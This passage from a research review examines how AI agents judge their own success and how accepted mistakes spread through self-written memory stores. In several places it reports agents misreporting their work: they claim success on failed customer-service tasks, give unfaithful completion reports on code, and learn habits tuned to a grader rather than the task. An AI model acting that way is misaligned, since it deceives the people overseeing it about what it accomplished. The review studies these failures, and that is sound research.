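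The verdicts also determine which skills HyperSkill deletes. Each skill has a utility score,

γ = 0.7 × (successes / retrievals) + 0.3 × (step efficiency)

where step efficiency runs from 0 for the slowest attempts to 1 for the fastest. At regular intervals, the system deletes any skill that it has retrieved at least three times and whose score is below 0.2. Suppose that it retrieves a useless skill for three slow attempts and all three fail. With correct verdicts the score is 0, and the system deletes the skill. If the agent mistakenly accepts just one of the three attempts, the score rises to 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23, and the skill stays.

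Xu and colleagues tested self-judgement with GPT-4o on three benchmarks of web research and tool use. They report that the agent retained 88% to 97% of its performance, but they calculated this by dividing its score with self-judgement by its score with correct answers. Both scores include what the agent could already do before it learned. The last column of the table divides the gains instead.

| Benchmark | No memory | Verdicts from the answer key | Self-judgement | Published retention | Gain retained |
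|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBench | 54.00% | 62.00% | 60.00% | 96.8% | 75% |
| GAIA | 32.73% | 44.24% | 38.87% | 87.7% | 53% |
| WebWalkerQA | 46.47% | 51.18% | 47.33% | 92.4% | 18% |

Xu and colleagues report that an agent learning from self-judgement retains 92.4% of the score it gets with correct verdicts on WebWalkerQA, but an agent with no memory would "retain" 91% by the same measure. Dividing the gains over the no-memory agent, rather than the total scores, shows the loss, although the results are rough because the benchmarks are small. With correct verdicts, the agent solved 8 more of the 170 WebWalkerQA tasks than it did without memory, and with self-judgement it solved one or two more. The GAIA result is more informative, with 19 more of 165 tasks solved under correct verdicts and about 10 more under self-judgement.

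Xu and colleagues suggest that HyperSkill tolerates wrong verdicts because it ranks skills by how many related attempts contain them, so an occasional mistake has little effect. That seems right for random mistakes. But the ranking doesn't measure how often a skill helped. If the agent makes the same mistake on many similar tasks and approves it each time, the resulting skill would rank high.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies on self-judgement from the start. After each judged attempt, it writes several memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the strategy itself. It also learns from failures, but the agent later reads only the lesson, not the old wrong answer. Showing the agent its old wrong answers lowered scores in StreamBench.

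On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the success rate rose with all three models:

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 4.6 |

The agents also needed fewer steps. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores only routines from successful attempts, gained 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and lost 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

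These results are good evidence that an agent can improve without correct answers. The comparison is between self-judged memory and no memory, so it does not show how much more the agent would have gained from correct verdicts. The agent's own account of events may also affect what it learns. Because web pages are long, Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's reasoning in place of what it saw on them. If the agent misread a page, a judge working from that record might be unable to tell.

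ReasoningBank's gains also depend on the setting. Xu and colleagues ran it on their own benchmarks, where it added 0.6 to 3.0 points with GPT-4o. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, it added 5.3 points on WebWalkerQA but lowered scores by 3.0 points on xBench and 2.4 points on GAIA. These runs changed the models, tasks and surrounding agent software, so they don't isolate the effect of self-judgement.

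### A robot without a grader

In physical tasks, the agent can observe what happened but often gets no feedback on whether it was right. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with PhysRSI-eval, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated two-armed robot. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) After each attempt, the agent revises a workspace of notes, skills and code.

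In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received from earlier rounds. They used six tasks, including plugging in a charger and pouring liquid into a cup, and ran two series of six rounds on each. The objects' positions changed every round, so the agent could not simply repeat a successful movement. The table shows the number of successes in the last three rounds of each series, out of 36 attempts per condition.

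| Information from earlier rounds | Successes out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Workspace, grader's feedback, images and action records | 15 |
| Workspace and grader's feedback only | 17 |
| Everything except images | 12 |
| Everything except the grader's feedback | 5 |
| Nothing | 3 |

The last row is close to the control that Jiang recommends, because the agent gets the same number of attempts but cannot learn from them. Over that baseline, the agent gained 12 successes with full information and 2 without the grader's feedback, so it kept about 17% of the gain. The exact percentage means little, because the counts are small and attempts within a series depend on one another. Still, removing the grader's feedback cut successes from 15 to 5, which is a large drop and much larger than the effect of removing the images.

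The agent without the grader still had a lot of evidence. It could see the scene through cameras during each attempt, reread its notes, and look at images and action records from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues did not count success flags for individual steps as grader feedback, so some may have remained in the records. The agent lost the overall result, the score and the reason for failure. The experiment removed all three together, so it can't show which mattered most.

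The agent may have misjudged what it saw. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks, in which the model's reports of its progress did not match the actual conditions for completing them. If an agent wrongly believes it has plugged in a charger, it has no reason to change its method.

A common substitute for an answer key on reasoning problems is to have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This method is also unavailable for robots because, as Jiang points out, there is no simple way to check whether two sequences of robot movements are equivalent, and every additional physical attempt is expensive.

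### When the questions are enough

In one experiment, correct answers did not raise the agent's score. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who talk to an assistant over a long time while their circumstances change. The assistant has to remember those changes to give personal advice. After each period, it answers ten questions about the person's situation, and the correct answers change from period to period.

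The agent could improve by rewriting the instructions that control what it records. Cheng and colleagues gave it either no feedback, only the questions from the test, or complete feedback with the questions, its own answers and the correct answers. They measured the result with

memory score = (accuracy − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy with perfect memory − accuracy of random guessing)

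and divided the agent's failures into three kinds. In a write failure, the agent never recorded the necessary fact properly. In a read failure, it recorded the fact but could not recall it later. In a utilisation failure, it knew all the relevant facts and still gave the wrong answer.

| Feedback | Memory score | Write failures | Read failures | Utilisation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 29.3% | 24.2% | 11.8% |
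| Questions only | 0.197 | 29.1% | 23.5% | 11.0% |
| Complete | 0.197 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 13.6% |

Feedback raised the memory score by 0.025 with or without the correct answers, so the agent kept 100% of its gain without them. Complete feedback did help it record facts more reliably, but it then made more mistakes in using them, and failures totaled 63.6% in both conditions. The gain with complete feedback was also small, so there was little improvement to lose.

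A question can be useful without its answer because it shows the agent what kind of information will matter later. With feedback, the agent replaced general instructions with specific ones. For example, it turned a vague rule about recording skill levels into one about teaching approaches, and created a category for "choir logistics". Deployed assistants already get this sort of evidence, since every request indicates what the user cares about. This evidence can help them decide what to remember, but it cannot correct a false belief about the user.

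### Learning the grader instead of the task

The AMemGym result may also reflect preparation for the test. The benchmark repeatedly asks the same questions about each person, so an agent that has seen them can tailor its memory to them. Grader feedback carries a similar risk. In ContinualSkillBench, agents wrote advice about the judge into their skills.

ACE's design also allows such learning. The Curator is prompted to write content that will help future answers agree with the ground truth. This is mostly legitimate in FiNER, where the task is to apply a standard set of financial categories. It is less clearly legitimate in Formula, where Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly. A lesson about the expected number format could therefore raise the score without improving the agent's grasp of finance.

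Comparing an agent's gains with and without a visible grader can exaggerate how much useful learning is lost without it. Suppose an agent gains 10 points with the grader, but 4 of those come from habits that raise only that grader's scores. Without the grader it gains 5 points, all of them useful. The gain retained is 50%, but the agent has kept 5 of the 6 useful points, or 83%. None of the experiments above separates useful gains from those specific to the grader.

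*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* argues that an improving system must not be able to tune itself to the test tasks. This prevents an agent from memorising the test, but if the same grader marks both practice and test tasks, what the agent has learned about the grader still raises its final score. A second grader with different biases, or an expert who checks whether the work is useful, could reveal this effect.

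Agents can also adapt to the specific tasks they practise on. When Li and colleagues had the robot agent practise on a single arrangement of objects, it succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on that arrangement and 27 of 60 on new ones. Agents that had practised on changing arrangements succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts on new ones when they used only their saved workspace. Practising on one arrangement therefore did not make the agent noticeably worse on new ones, but its score on the familiar arrangement greatly overstated how well it would do on them.

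## How accurately agents judge their own success

In self-judgement, a model reads the task and a record of the attempt, then returns a verdict, a score or a probability of success. Some memory systems store only the attempts that the judge accepts. The database agent of Asadolahi and colleagues stores every attempt with a grade of 1 or 0. It retrieves the grade with the attempt, so a wrong grade makes it treat a bad example as a good one.

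Judges also differ in what they can examine. Some see only the final answer or a transcript, while others can look up sources, open the files the agent edited, or query the database it changed.

### How often models accept their own wrong answers

Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about five points either way.

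The paper does not treat these figures as a ranking, because the procedure for determining which answers were correct differed between the models. A stricter procedure, for example, would count more borderline answers as wrong, and a model that accepted those answers would then be measured as more lenient, even if it had good reason to accept them.

Leniency also varies for a single model. In a store of 300 answers that the researchers used for further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 144, of which only 15 were correct. It accepted 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, a leniency of at least 45%. About 90% of the accepted answers were wrong, mainly because the model answered so few questions correctly.

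### Errors that the agent and the judge share

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong, and two judges each misjudge 20 of them. One judge makes mistakes at random. It accepts 8 of the wrong attempts and rejects 12 of the correct ones, so the store receives 48 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones. The other judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent. It accepts all 60 correct attempts and 20 wrong ones that contain mistakes it would have made too. Both judges are 80% accurate, but 14% of the store is wrong with the first judge and 25% with the second.

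Requiring approval from a second judge widens the difference. If that judge makes independent random errors, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong falls from 14% to about 4%, though the system also rejects ten more correct attempts. A second judge with the same gaps as the agent changes nothing, because it accepts the same 20 mistakes.

The table gives fuller results from the test in which Asadolahi and colleagues had other judges regrade the 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. It shows how strongly each judge's scores correlated with the truth and how strongly its errors correlated with the errors in Haiku's own grades.

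| Judge | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the self-grade's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sampled repeatedly for consistency | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Best possible combination of the three | 0.42 | 0.30 |
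| Verifier that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The larger GPT models judged correctness better, but they also shared more of Haiku's errors than the smallest one did. The two strongest judges' errors had a correlation of 0.69, and when all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination of judges fitted to the correct answers did much worse than the verifier that looked up evidence. Independent errors alone were not enough either, since checking Haiku's answers for consistency produced errors unlike those in its grades but gave little information about whether the answers were correct.

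The comparison favours looking things up, because a good source is close to an answer key for a factual question, and many tasks have nothing like it. The test also covers only one model's answers, and all three outside judges came from the same developer.

### Why panels of judges add little

A panel with models from many developers might seem more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on questions about how two short texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

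n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges had been independent. Judges inevitably share some errors because they tend to fail on hard questions, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and at most about a third on any dataset in a finer analysis.

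Other research is more favourable to panels, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that panels improved judges' consistency by up to 15%. Their measures count contradictions, such as a preference that flips when two answers swap places, so a panel that always approved the same mistake would still look perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

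### Judging whole attempts

An agent often ends an attempt with a message that describes the result, and that message can mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service attempts by eight models. The agents claimed success in 45% of the failures in an airline setting, 47% in a shop, and 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result.

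Advani then gave five judges a mix of false and genuine successes. The metric was AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random example from one group above one from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even with the full task specification. Confident wording raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36, whether or not the task had succeeded. The test was deliberately hard, because it left out failures that the agents had admitted, and the judges could not query the database.

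Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. This score measures how well judges separate false claims of success from admitted failures. It is a poor measure of their accuracy because a perfect judge would reject both and score about 0.5.

Several studies allow a comparison between judges that only read about an attempt and judges that can investigate it. In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash both operated phones and computers and judged the results. A simple judge used a single call to assess what it was given. VeriCUA's judge first explored the app and listed the task's requirements, then checked each one by looking at the screen, reading files or querying databases. It did not accept the agent's completion message as proof. It could also abstain, which counts as a rejection in the figures below.

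*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 attempts by various agents at web research, file and database work, and office tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested current models as judges on 292 attempts at website tasks from AgentRewardBench, which has expert labels. The judges saw the agent's steps and the text of the final page. Their precision (the share of accepted attempts that were correct) was 77% to 89%. Since 32% of the attempts had succeeded, this implies a leniency of roughly 2% to 9%.

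The last column divides leniency by sensitivity, so a lower value means a cleaner store.

| Task | Judge | Leniency | Sensitivity | Leniency / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Gemini 3 Flash, single call | 15.4% | 69.7% | 0.22 |
| Phone apps | Gemini 3 Flash, investigating | 7.7% | 87.9% | 0.09 |
| Desktop apps | Gemini 3 Flash, single call | 27.9% | 75.0% | 0.37 |
| Desktop apps | Gemini 3 Flash, investigating | 13.9% | 71.3% | 0.19 |
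| Spreadsheets | GPT-5 mini, no tools | 36.8% | 64.9% | 0.57 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5 mini, with tools | 8.8% | 75.4% | 0.12 |
| File management | GPT-5 mini, no tools | 42.3% | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| File management | GPT-5 mini, with tools | 38.0% | 74.7% | 0.51 |
| Web research | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 20.6% | 50.7% | 0.41 |
| Web research | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 36.1% | 82.6% | 0.44 |
| Websites | Several current models, text only | about 2–9% | 35–65% | about 0.06–0.14 |

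When the same model served as agent and judge, investigating roughly halved leniency on phones and desktops. But overall scores can mislead. In web research with DeepSeek, tools raised the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, from 63 to 82, but also raised its leniency from 21% to 36%. A store that relied on its verdicts would therefore contain a slightly larger share of errors than before.

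*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports a similar case, in which Kev-4B, a small model for quick decisions, had the best F1 score on the website attempts because it recognised 88% of the successes. Its precision was only 65%, which implies a leniency of about 22%, well above that of the stricter models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends choosing the acceptance threshold according to how the verdicts will be used.

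A judge with access to the evidence can still misjudge an attempt. In one of Shi and colleagues' file tasks, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and worked out the correct reading of the instruction, but still accepted the attempt because it considered the agent's interpretation defensible.

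Human labels can also be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench that had been labelled successful and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had chosen a mobile screenshot when the task asked for a desktop one. If such mislabelled attempts are common, the judges are more lenient on websites than the table shows.

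At best, a judge can be accurate enough to estimate an agent's overall performance. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a judge with 90.9% accuracy that closely tracked human estimates of success across 24 agents. An agent's overall success rate is easier to get right than the individual verdicts, because false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel, but memory systems rely on the individual verdicts. The same study also trained agents on judges' verdicts, and of two equally accurate judges, the more precise one produced the better agent.

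### Code and research reports

The newest judges can be too quick to reject successful attempts. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models to find the mistake in 47 failed coding attempts and included 10 successful ones as decoys. GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in all but 1 of the failures, but also in 8 of the 10 successes. GPT-5.5 reported no mistake in 11 of the failures, and the older o3 reported none in 13. Two human annotators, who read 30 of the failures, reported no mistake in 11 and 7 of them, but flagged at most one success. The samples are small, and asking a judge to locate a mistake probably encourages it to report one.

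*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents by planting a single flaw in a record of an agent's work or in its final report. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in reports. These results show that judges often miss flaws in long records, but they don't measure leniency, because a tie counted as a failure and one flaw does not always make an attempt fail. Judging only the affected step raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%. In practice, a judge would have to check every step to get that benefit, since the flaw's location would be unknown.

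### Overconfidence

A system can use an estimated probability of success instead of a verdict, and store only the attempts above some threshold. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult software tasks. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model read the patch and the surrounding code and estimated the chance that the patch worked.

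| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values mean that the reviewers gave good and bad patches similar scores, so no threshold can keep out many bad patches without also excluding many good ones. This problem is more serious than overestimation alone, which a stricter threshold would solve.

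Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch. This held for all three models, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads the reviewer to overestimate the chance of success. For a task about a browser's dark mode, the estimate was 45% beforehand, with a warning about a specific setting the agent might not know. The reviewer raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the patch, but the patch failed.

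When the reviewer was told to look for bugs, the share of failed patches that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Gemini and Claude became somewhat better at telling good patches from bad ones, but again the differences were not significant.

Asking another model to judge the patches did not remove the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both favoured GPT's patches, and every combination of models overestimated success. When the three models made predictions before the work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

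*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but still considers confidence useful for ranking attempts. It cites a survey that observed that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the memory in an agent's context grows. If so, a learning agent may become more overconfident as its memory store fills up.

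A model may contain better information about its success than its outputs show. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activations of three small models working on command-line, database and Python tasks, and these predictions consistently beat ones based on the models' outputs. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

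### When self-judgement is good enough

The best argument for self-judgement is that checking can be much easier than solving. Finding a time when ten people can meet may take a long search, but confirming that a proposed time is free takes ten lookups. An agent could therefore fail at a task and still recognise the failure. Checking the answer to a factual question from memory is no easier than answering it, because both require recalling the same fact.

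*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* applies this idea to simulated customer service and to AppWorld. Before deployment, the agent's own model writes one to three strict judges for each setting, using only public material such as the company's policy. After each attempt, a program runs read-only queries on the resulting records and passes the results to the judges. With GPT-5.5, the judges wrongly accepted at most 10 attempts per setting but wrongly rejected dozens to hundreds. In the airline setting, they accepted only 6% of the tasks, although the agent had completed 66%.

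That strictness did little harm because a rejection only led to a second try, and the system kept the first attempt unless the second scored clearly higher. The agent beat a plain agent by 7.8 points in one set of matched runs and by 6.0 in another, though the second result could be due to chance. The same strictness would discard most of the useful experience if a system stored only accepted attempts. A less strict version, calibrated with ten expert verdicts per setting, had a leniency of 13% to 53%.

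For software, a judge that can run tests has an advantage over one that only reads the code, as Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers did. But passing tests can create false confidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to make sure certain database tables had the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that everything was complete. But its code skipped tables whose keys were already in the new format, even if their indexes were missing, and neither test covered that case.

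The most favourable evidence comes from websites, phone and desktop apps, spreadsheets and simulated service databases, most of which let a judge inspect the result directly. Inspection helped less with file management, and judges did poorly on factual questions without sources, patches they could read but not run, and long research records. None of these studies covers work such as legal strategy or hiring, where evidence of success may not exist until long after the agent has stored its lesson.

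## How an accepted mistake spreads through memory

When a judge accepts a wrong answer to a single question, the mistake usually affects only that question. A learning agent, however, saves the answer in memory and may later retrieve it and treat it as proven advice. The mistake spreads if the agent follows that advice on a similar task and then accepts the result.

### One mistake in the loop

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rules forbid an agent from paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, and the payment fails. It concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and it stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

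Suppose another customer later wants to change a reservation and offers to pay with a travel certificate. The agent finds its earlier note, because the requests are similar, and follows it. If the booking system accepts the payment this time, even though company policy forbids it, the agent sees a success and writes a second note confirming the first. If the payment fails again, the agent can attribute the failure to some other detail and keep the method.

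Zhu and colleagues call this a self-confirmation trap. The agent makes an error during a task, then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies that error. A note that correctly records the failed payment and warns against repeating the error is not a trap. The definition also leaves out mistakes that first appear when the agent writes the lesson, although these can do just as much harm. In the example, the feedback was accurate because the payment did fail, but the agent misunderstood why.

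Three annotators checked lessons from retail customer-service tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When an agent reflected on its own attempt and stored the result directly, 22% of its lessons were traps. With ReasoningBank, which also relies on self-judgement, 16% were. The share across all tasks would probably be lower, because the sample left out tasks with no failed attempts.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how traps affect later tasks. They selected held-out tasks for which the agent retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran them with the original lesson, without it, and with a corrected version. Each condition had 60 runs.

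| Lesson in memory | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, and the lesson raised that to 50%. These figures measure the harm once an agent has retrieved a trap, but not how often agents retrieve one.

Agents often act on wrong memories right away. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong advice on 77 website tasks and kept it in view at every step. Each model's first action followed the advice on 63% to 72% of the tasks. On the tasks where it did, the models' success rates were 23% to 49% without memory and 17% to 31% with the wrong advice. The better models lost the most. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. Agents also rarely recovered. When wrong advice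 led two Qwen models away from the actions they would have taken without memory, they returned to those actions in only 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 27% to 42% when the advice was helpful.

The advice in that experiment was written to mislead, and the 77 tasks were ones on which memory had already changed the outcome for at least one model. Both choices probably exaggerate the effect. However, wrong advice also lowered success by 10 to 26 points on a separate set of 231 tasks not selected this way. It had no clear effect on very short tasks of about three steps.

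### How errors build up

Asadolahi and colleagues model the whole loop. Let p be the share of wrong entries among those the agent trusts, meaning those it graded as correct. The agent's error rate rises with p:

e(p) = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is the error rate when none of the trusted entries are wrong, and κ (kappa) measures how much wrong entries raise that rate. If κ is 0.38, raising the share of wrong entries by 10 percentage points raises the error rate by 3.8 percentage points. The error rate cannot exceed 1.

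The share of wrong attempts among those the agent accepts follows the earlier single-pass formula, except that the error rate now depends on the store:

q(p) = e(p)ℓ / (e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s)

Asadolahi and colleagues measured κ = 0.38 for their database agent on BIRD. The table shows the results of applying the formula repeatedly with this value, starting from a clean store and keeping the other values as before (e₀ = 0.32, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90).

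| Pass | Wrong share of trusted entries | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of newly accepted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| After many passes | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The share of wrong entries settles at 0.45, the fixed point where newly accepted entries contain the same share of mistakes as the entries the agent learned from. A real memory store would approach this level more slowly because it keeps older entries.

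If this agent trusted every attempt, 52% of its entries would eventually be wrong. Grading lowers that share by only 7 points at the fixed point. Halving the leniency to 0.38 would lower the share to 22%.

An inflated grade can give a wrong entry more influence through retrieval ranking or through trust. Ranking matters if the retriever favors entries with high grades. In the model, the chance of retrieving an entry with grade Q is proportional to exp(Q/T), so a smaller T favors high grades more strongly. For example, a store might hold 60 correct entries and 40 wrong ones, with T set to 0.5. If the agent grades correct entries 1 and wrong ones 0, wrong entries make up about 8% of what it retrieves. If it grades them all 1, they make up 40%. Inflating the grades of wrong entries by b multiplies their share by at most exp(b/T), which is about 7.4 in this example, where b is 1.

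The BIRD agent retrieves the four most similar entries regardless of their grades, so an inflated grade can affect the agent only by making it more likely to trust and copy the entry.

The loop can corrupt the whole store only if an agent with entirely wrong entries would fail every task, which requires e₀ + κ ≥ 1. Otherwise, the agent still gets some tasks right, which keeps adding correct entries. With the other BIRD values unchanged, κ would have to be at least 0.68, well above the measured 0.38. Even when all four retrieved entries were trusted and wrong, the agent still answered 39% of those questions correctly.

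A strict judge can protect an agent that is very easily misled, as long as its store does not start out almost entirely wrong. With e₀ = 0.20, κ = 0.85, ℓ = 0.20 and s = 0.90, a store that starts clean settles at about 7% wrong, while one that starts more than 92% wrong ends up completely wrong.

### What the BIRD scores add

In the real store, 42% of the trusted entries were wrong, close to the predicted 45% and well above the 28% from a single pass. Asadolahi and colleagues take this as evidence that errors compound, but the agent's scores suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap between 28% and 42%.

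The agent with self-graded memory answered 54.0% of BIRD's 1,534 questions correctly, averaged over two runs with different question orders. The same agent without memory answered 52.4% correctly. The memory raised the score slightly even though it contained many accepted mistakes.

The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it had graded its answers with the same leniency and sensitivity, about 43% of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. That is almost exactly the share in the real store, even though this agent never reads its earlier answers and so could not have spread a mistake.

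The single-pass figure is lower because it starts from the agent's 32% error rate on questions for which it retrieved no accepted mistakes. Those questions may have been easier. If a database is confusing, the agent will tend to fail on many questions about it, with or without memory. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by estimating κ separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions. The estimates stayed between 0.32 and 0.40, but three difficulty levels may not capture what makes a particular database hard for a particular model.

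Another of their checks suggests that shared difficulty plays a part. They recalculated κ from the eight most similar entries instead of four, without running the agent again, and κ rose from 0.38 to 0.44. They conclude that wrong entries do more harm when an agent retrieves more of them. But the agent never saw the four extra entries, so those entries can't have misled it.

The value of κ therefore probably overstates the harm from stored mistakes. They do cause some harm, since the agent's score rose when the researchers marked down suspicious entries, but on BIRD the benefit of consulting past queries was larger. The researchers did not test the same agent with correct grades, so its gain retained is unknown.

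Zhu and colleagues also found little overall harm from direct self-reflection, the method that produced traps in 22% of the lessons they checked. On held-out tasks in three customer-service settings, the agent averaged 76.5% with this method and 76.4% without memory. The agent learned almost nothing that carried over to new tasks.

### A store that never deletes anything

An average over many questions can hide what happens to a single fact. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed one fact at a time in an append-only store, which only adds records. In their main experiment, the fact was a figure about an invented company, so no model could know it from training. The store began with ten records, and in most runs nine of them gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at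 random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store, with no judge to reject wrong answers.

Almost every run ended with a memory store that was mostly right or mostly wrong. Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended mostly wrong, 39 ended mostly right and 8 ended in between. The average share of false entries was representative of only 8.2% of the runs, by a criterion the researchers set in advance. Stronger models also had this problem. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly wrong store.

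Two runs with the same model, Gemma 3 27B, had very different outcomes. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, it still gave the true figure. The share of false records fell to 32% after 20 steps and 7% by the end, and the model answered correctly 148 times out of 150. In the other run, its first answer was false, and it never gave the true figure. By the end, 159 of the 160 records were false, and the only true one had been there from the start.

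Chen and colleagues explain the results with the copy probability, γ(φ). This is the chance that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the records it reads are false. If f is the false share of a store with n records, the expected change at each step is approximately

(γ̄(f) − f) / n

where γ̄(f) is the copy probability averaged over the random draws. The false share tends to fall if the model gives false answers less often than they occur in the store, and to rise if it gives them more often.

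For four of the five models, the false share initially fell on average, but most of their runs still ended mostly wrong. The copy probability rises with the number of false records the model reads, so a few early false answers make later ones more likely. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the model with a simulated coin that gave false answers 30% of the time, whatever the store contained. With the coin, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range, where few runs with the real models ended.

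A few false records can also spread if the model repeats them often enough. Suppose the model reads k records at each step and a small share f of the store is false. The share of steps that include a false record is then about kf. If the model repeats that record with probability γ, the share of new answers that are false is about kfγ, which is more than f when γ is greater than 1/k. With eight records, a false one therefore tends to spread if the model repeats it more than 12.5% of the time.

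The threshold also worked for real facts. In an experiment with 36 facts about capital cities, it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. Models copied false answers less often when they knew the fact well. When every record they read was false, they copied the false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. They copied it every time for invented facts, so the main experiment overstates the risk for facts a model already knows.

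Chen and colleagues state several limits. Each store tracked only one fact, and the program drew records at random, while most memory systems retrieve the most similar ones. In a smaller experiment, similarity-based retrieval changed the results considerably:

| False records at the start | Runs ending mostly wrong, random retrieval | Runs ending mostly wrong, similarity-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|
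| 1 of 10 | 53% | 3% |
| 9 of 10 | 93% | 100% |

The similarity-based retriever kept returning nearly the same records, so the store usually moved towards whichever answer was more common at the start. The researchers make no claim about how often such failures occur in deployed systems, and they cannot explain why most runs are decided within the first few steps.

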